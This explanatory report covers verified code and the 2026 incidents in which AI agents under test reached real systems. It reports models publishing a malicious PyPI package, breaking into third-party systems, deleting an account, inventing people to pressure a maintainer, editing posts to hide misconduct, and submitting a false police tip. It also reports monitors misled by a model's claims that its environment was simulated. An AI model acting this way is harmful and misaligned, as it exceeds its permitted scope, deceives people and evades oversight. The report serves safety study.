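Ten agents built lean-zip, a file-compression program with proofs in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. That would also be true of a program that left the data unchanged, so lean-zip needs its other theorems, which cover the compression format itself. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes having Claude attack the program with more than 105 million generated inputs. Claude found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses. It also found a way to crash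 lean-zip through its archive reader, which had no proofs.

A proof also assumes that the compiler translates the program faithfully, that linked libraries behave as described and that the processor works. The Rust studies add the assumption that the Lean version behaves like the original. Serbanuta and colleagues ran both versions on 19,555 test cases and found no difference, which is good evidence that the versions match but doesn't prove it.

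The checker can also be wrong. In July, the developers of Lean (2026) fixed a kernel bug that let a malicious program obtain a "proof" of any statement. The attack worked even against the comparator, a tool that rebuilds an untrusted proof in a sandbox and compares its theorem with a trusted copy. They had fixed another kernel bug six days earlier.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a different failure, caused by a gap between Lean's logic and its compiled code. The editor showed check marks beside a nonsense proof of the theorem, but the proof's list of axioms showed that it relied on the compiler. The Lean manual recommends reading that list, and it classifies unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious. Running an agent's proof through the comparator therefore makes sense, even though the tool isn't infallible.

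Specifications often leave out speed. In five cases, Vero's agents replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that was easier to verify. They met all 250 specifications this way, compared with 201 when they had to use the original code. Proofs can also help make code faster. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents searched for faster versions of 189 verified functions and proved that each replacement gave the same results. They found 156 improvements, though the median gain was only about 12%.

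It's easy to leave side effects out of a specification too. A specification of the payment file doesn't stop the program from also sending the bank details to a stranger, unless the language or the specification limits what the program can access. The firm would still need a sandbox.

### Where proofs are practical now

Proofs work best for self-contained code with a precise definition of correct behavior, especially when a mistake would be serious. Slides from Lean (2026) describe Microsoft verifying the Rust code in its cryptography library SymCrypt, and Google building proof tools for code that handles memory directly. File and network formats are also good candidates because published standards define them. Lahiri reports that a system called 3DGen has produced verified parsers for 20 network formats. Asymptotic, the company behind the VeriContest result, has used its verifier on code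 for the Solana blockchain since June.

Programs that share changing data or run many tasks at once are harder to prove correct. Aegis excludes programs that use hash tables, a common way to look up data, and Vero has no projects in which several processes run at once. Some jobs have no precise definition, such as reading a supplier's badly laid out PDF or deciding whether an invoice looks suspicious.

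The invoice firm could therefore split the clerk's script in two. Ordinary code would read the invoices and write the bank's file, and a small verified function would decide whom to pay and how much. The specification could require the function to pay each approved invoice once, subtract credit notes and use only bank accounts on file. To prevent double payments across months, the firm could give the function the list of past payments as an input. The rule would then apply to a single run, and agents proved that kind of property more reliably in Vero's piggy bank project. The clerk would still have to confirm the rules in plain language and make sure the list is complete.

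## Tests that reached real systems, and checks after release

A test of an AI agent assumes that the agent's actions stay inside the test. In the summer of 2026 that assumption failed at Anthropic and at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and models under test acted against people who were not involved.

### Anthropic's open connection

Anthropic measures how well its models can hack by setting them capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into another machine to retrieve hidden information. Irregular, an outside testing company, built the exercises that went wrong. Each model was told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The instructions also didn't list which machines a model could attack, so the supposed lack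 of internet access was the only limit on its targets.

In September, Anthropic described four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The incidents took place over seven runs of 10 to 34 hours each.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 outside machines installed it before PyPI removed it within the hour. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security companies that examine new packages in sandboxes. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.
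- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted an account.
- An unreleased research model broke into a stranger's system and stopped when it realised that the system was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable by accident and tried to give up, but a fault in the harness disabled the command for doing so. It tried seven more times and also broke into a third party's machine.

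Anthropic noticed none of these incidents while they were happening. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped one of its tests and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its test runs, found three of the incidents and published them on 30 July. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR's independent investigation, it found the fourth, which dated from January. Two of the affected organisations hadn't detected the activity before Anthropic told them, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*.

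Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they were using was simulated. By September it no longer took those statements at face value. When its researchers showed individual results from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

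Anthropic has since added monitors that halt a test when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Outside partners must now meet requirements before they run unreleased models without the usual safeguards. The company's pre-release tests also include an exercise with no permitted solution, a situation it had not tested in this form before.

### AISI's deliberate connection

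AISI's agents had internet access by design, not through a faulty barrier. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models attacked two simulated networks in 122 runs so that AISI could compare the networks. The agents were online because they needed to download tools and because a human attacker would have internet access too. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It assumed that the agents would use the connection only for their task. It had accepted that risk with earlier models and concedes that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

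Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team saw data leaving through an anonymity network, and AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring, since nobody had set up a monitor for the test itself.

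Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), but that figure is a poor estimate of how often one agent would misbehave alone. The usual arithmetic for repeated tests assumes that one run can't affect another. In these tests, one agent publicly left accounts and instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. A fault in the task description also led some agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed, though others misbehaved with correct instructions.

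AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing resumed around the start of October, after AISI tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. Staff now have to justify each grant of internet access, and they check that a test can be solved in the intended way.

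### Telling the model that its target was real

If Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer only because it thought he or she was part of the exercise, better information should have stopped it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes a test of this, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. On long tasks, a harness periodically replaces the agent's history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements suggesting or saying outright that the maintainer was a real person, unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the outside world's responses. In separate copies of the same situation, they asked the model whether the attack would harm anyone.

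After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked as often as before. With all 16 edits, it attacked in every sample. Anthropic ran similar experiments on the PyPI incident and got somewhat different results.

| What the testers added for Mythos 5 | What the model did |
|---|---|
| AISI: 16 statements that the maintainer was real | Attacked in every sample |
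| AISI: the same, plus a section saying not to attack | Attacked in 3 of 25 samples |
| Anthropic: stronger signs that the internet was real | Carried on about as often as before |
| Anthropic: one line stating that the host was live and public | Never uploaded the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of samples |
| Anthropic: a reminder of the permitted targets, immediately before the next step | Stopped in 90% of samples |
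| Anthropic: the same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of samples |

A plain prohibition worked much better than evidence, but its effect faded within a few steps. An invoice agent may take hundreds of steps in a morning, so its vendor should have the harness block payments to unknown accounts rather than rely on one sentence in the opening instructions.

The gap between answers and actions also weakens any test that only asks questions. Järviniemi and colleagues found this gap in six of the seven models they replayed, although only three showed a clear gap on the simpler question of whether the maintainer was real. A firm that asks its agent whether it would pay money into a stranger's account will probably get the right answer and learn little, so it has to send the agent a false invoice and see whether the agent pays.

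A replay begins after the model has chosen its plan, so it is better at measuring whether a model stops than whether it would start. To measure whether models would start, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios. Each gives a model a cybersecurity challenge and records whether it attacks the software supply chain of people unrelated to the challenge. They tested eight recent models, including Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and found that Mythos 5 was not the only one that did so.

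The researchers left Astra out of the replay experiment because it recognised simulations so often that they couldn't trust the result. Newer Anthropic models also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, and models that suspected this generally didn't attack. A low attack rate in a simulation may therefore mean that a model behaves well or that it recognised the test.

Anthropic simulated a similar exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. The rate was 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1, 31% for Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. An automated auditor steered the models towards misconduct, so these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, but the gap between Mythos 5 and the other models is large enough to trust.

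### Conduct in tests and conduct at work

OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how often six models made the right decision in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. In each situation, an agent on a long task met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests.

Telling the agents that they were in a test did not significantly change the results. Telling them the test's purpose did, and correct and false descriptions moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose.

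The finding is consistent with the summer's incidents. A model that thinks it is in a hacking exercise may conclude that its targets aren't real and attack them, but it holds back if it thinks the exercise is testing its honesty. Testers therefore can't use a single correction factor to convert a test rate into a real one, because a test can overstate or understate the real rate depending on what the agent thinks is being tested. Scores are still useful for comparing products. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that the models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in production.

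### A false tip to the police

The other source of evidence is what agents do in ordinary use, if somebody reviews it. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) grouped a series of lesser incidents on real websites into four categories, including forms that Claude should not have submitted. The review covers Anthropic's tests and its staff's own use, so it doesn't show how customers' agents behave, but some of the models were already on sale. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and described most of the cases as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task.

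In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One of the pages was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

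Anthropic's model submitted the false tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police had not noticed it and called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. A harness that let the agent read pages but blocked every submission would not have depended on a complete list of forbidden actions.

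Another case is more like the invoice firm's. Anthropic asked Haiku 4.5 to stop before submitting a form, but it submitted several times because it expected one more confirmation page, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. An agent that learned to queue payments on a bank's practice site could make the same mistake if the real site has one fewer page. Anthropic then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and said it was changing its training.

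### What a log has to hold

Anthropic could reconstruct events from months earlier because it had kept the transcripts. SC Media's commentary raises the question of whether a customer could do the same. For example, a testing company might discover after three months that it had set up a harness wrongly, and would then need to know which customers' runs used that set-up. The commentary recommends that every test leave a record of the version, the configuration, the approval and any changes. The invoice firm's vendor also needs that record, among others, for its daily work.

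| Question somebody may ask later | What the log must hold |
|---|---|
| Which runs used the faulty set-up? | Versions of the model, harness, instructions and add-ons, the permissions, and who approved them |
| What did the agent do? | Every tool call, with its inputs, result and time |
| Did it reach anything outside? | Every address contacted, as recorded by the network and not by the agent |
| Why did the payment go through? | The clerk's approval, and what the clerk saw when giving it |

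The agent should not be able to change these records. When someone challenged the malicious code in public, AISI's agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts in stages, because there were too many for people to read. A first scan kept the 9.2 million (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

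Checking that a search finds known cases again is sensible, but four cases are too few for a strong test. A search that misses a fifth of all incidents would still find all four 41% of the time (0.8^4). A search should also start from a full list of runs and account for each one. Anthropic's July search overlooked the January incident because it missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. The severity threshold matters too, since a false police tip would not count as severe compared with a break-in.

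An agent's explanations can mislead an automated monitor. In the PyPI incident, one of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews finished transcripts, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos 5 kept writing that everything was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers removed the written reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A firm should therefore keep the reasoning for investigators but run at least one check on the actions alone.

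Reviewing logs reveals harm after it has happened, so checks before each action are more useful when money is at stake. Claude Code's auto mode has a classifier that can deny an action before it takes effect. Anthropic calculates that the classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because its instructions permitted hacking exercises.

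### When to test again

Tests can understate the effect of a small change in a model. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation, and staff found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version but now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's conduct.

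A vendor's tests can miss a change in the same way. Suppose an invoice agent mishandles 1% of doctored invoices and the next version mishandles 3%. A tester who sends the new version 100 doctored invoices will see at most one failure about a fifth of the time, and may well then conclude that nothing has changed. Detecting a change of that size reliably takes many hundreds of invoices, which takes little effort when a program can generate and score them.

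The vendor should repeat the full set of tests when it changes the model. After a change to the harness, it can concentrate on what the harness controls, such as permissions, blocked tools and the command that stops the agent, which failed in the Opus 4.6 incident. A new add-on or a wider permission also calls for a review of the threat model. AIUC-1's quarterly retests don't replace these checks.

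Tests also become outdated as models improve. OpenAI warns that an environment one generation of models takes for real may look obviously artificial to the next. AISI's safety precautions became outdated in a similar way, because it had judged open internet access acceptable for models that were less able to misuse it. Each new model is a reason to check again whether the test still resembles the work and still keeps the agent contained.

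### How realistic a test should be

Realism makes a test more informative and more dangerous. AISI argued for internet access in tests because without it testers underestimate what a model could do for a real attacker. The replay results also support the case for realism, because once a model recognises a simulation, the tester can no longer tell what it would do outside one. Anthropic's newer models misbehaved in its simulations only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake, so the company is unsure how far the misbehaviour rates apply to real systems.

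Järviniemi and colleagues think testers should count such misconduct as important evidence anyway, partly because some models also say they are in a simulation during real use. Their reading is safer, since the model that created the PyPI package had said it was in a simulation and was wrong.

Realistic tests can affect people who never agreed to take part, such as the open-source maintainer, the firm whose records Opus 4.7 downloaded and the Philadelphia police. AISI admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse result. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, while AISI still allows access where staff can justify it and is building finer network controls to keep some of the realism.

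The conflict is easier to resolve for an ordinary business agent, because its inputs can be real while its outputs are blocked. The invoice firm could give the agent copies of its real mail for a month and record the payments it tries to queue without sending them to the bank. The clerk would keep paying suppliers as usual and compare those payments with the agent's. The agent would have little reason to suspect a test, and no supplier could lose money. The trial can't show how the agent reacts when the bank rejects a payment or a supplier replies, so the firm should begin live use with a low payment limit and read the log every day.
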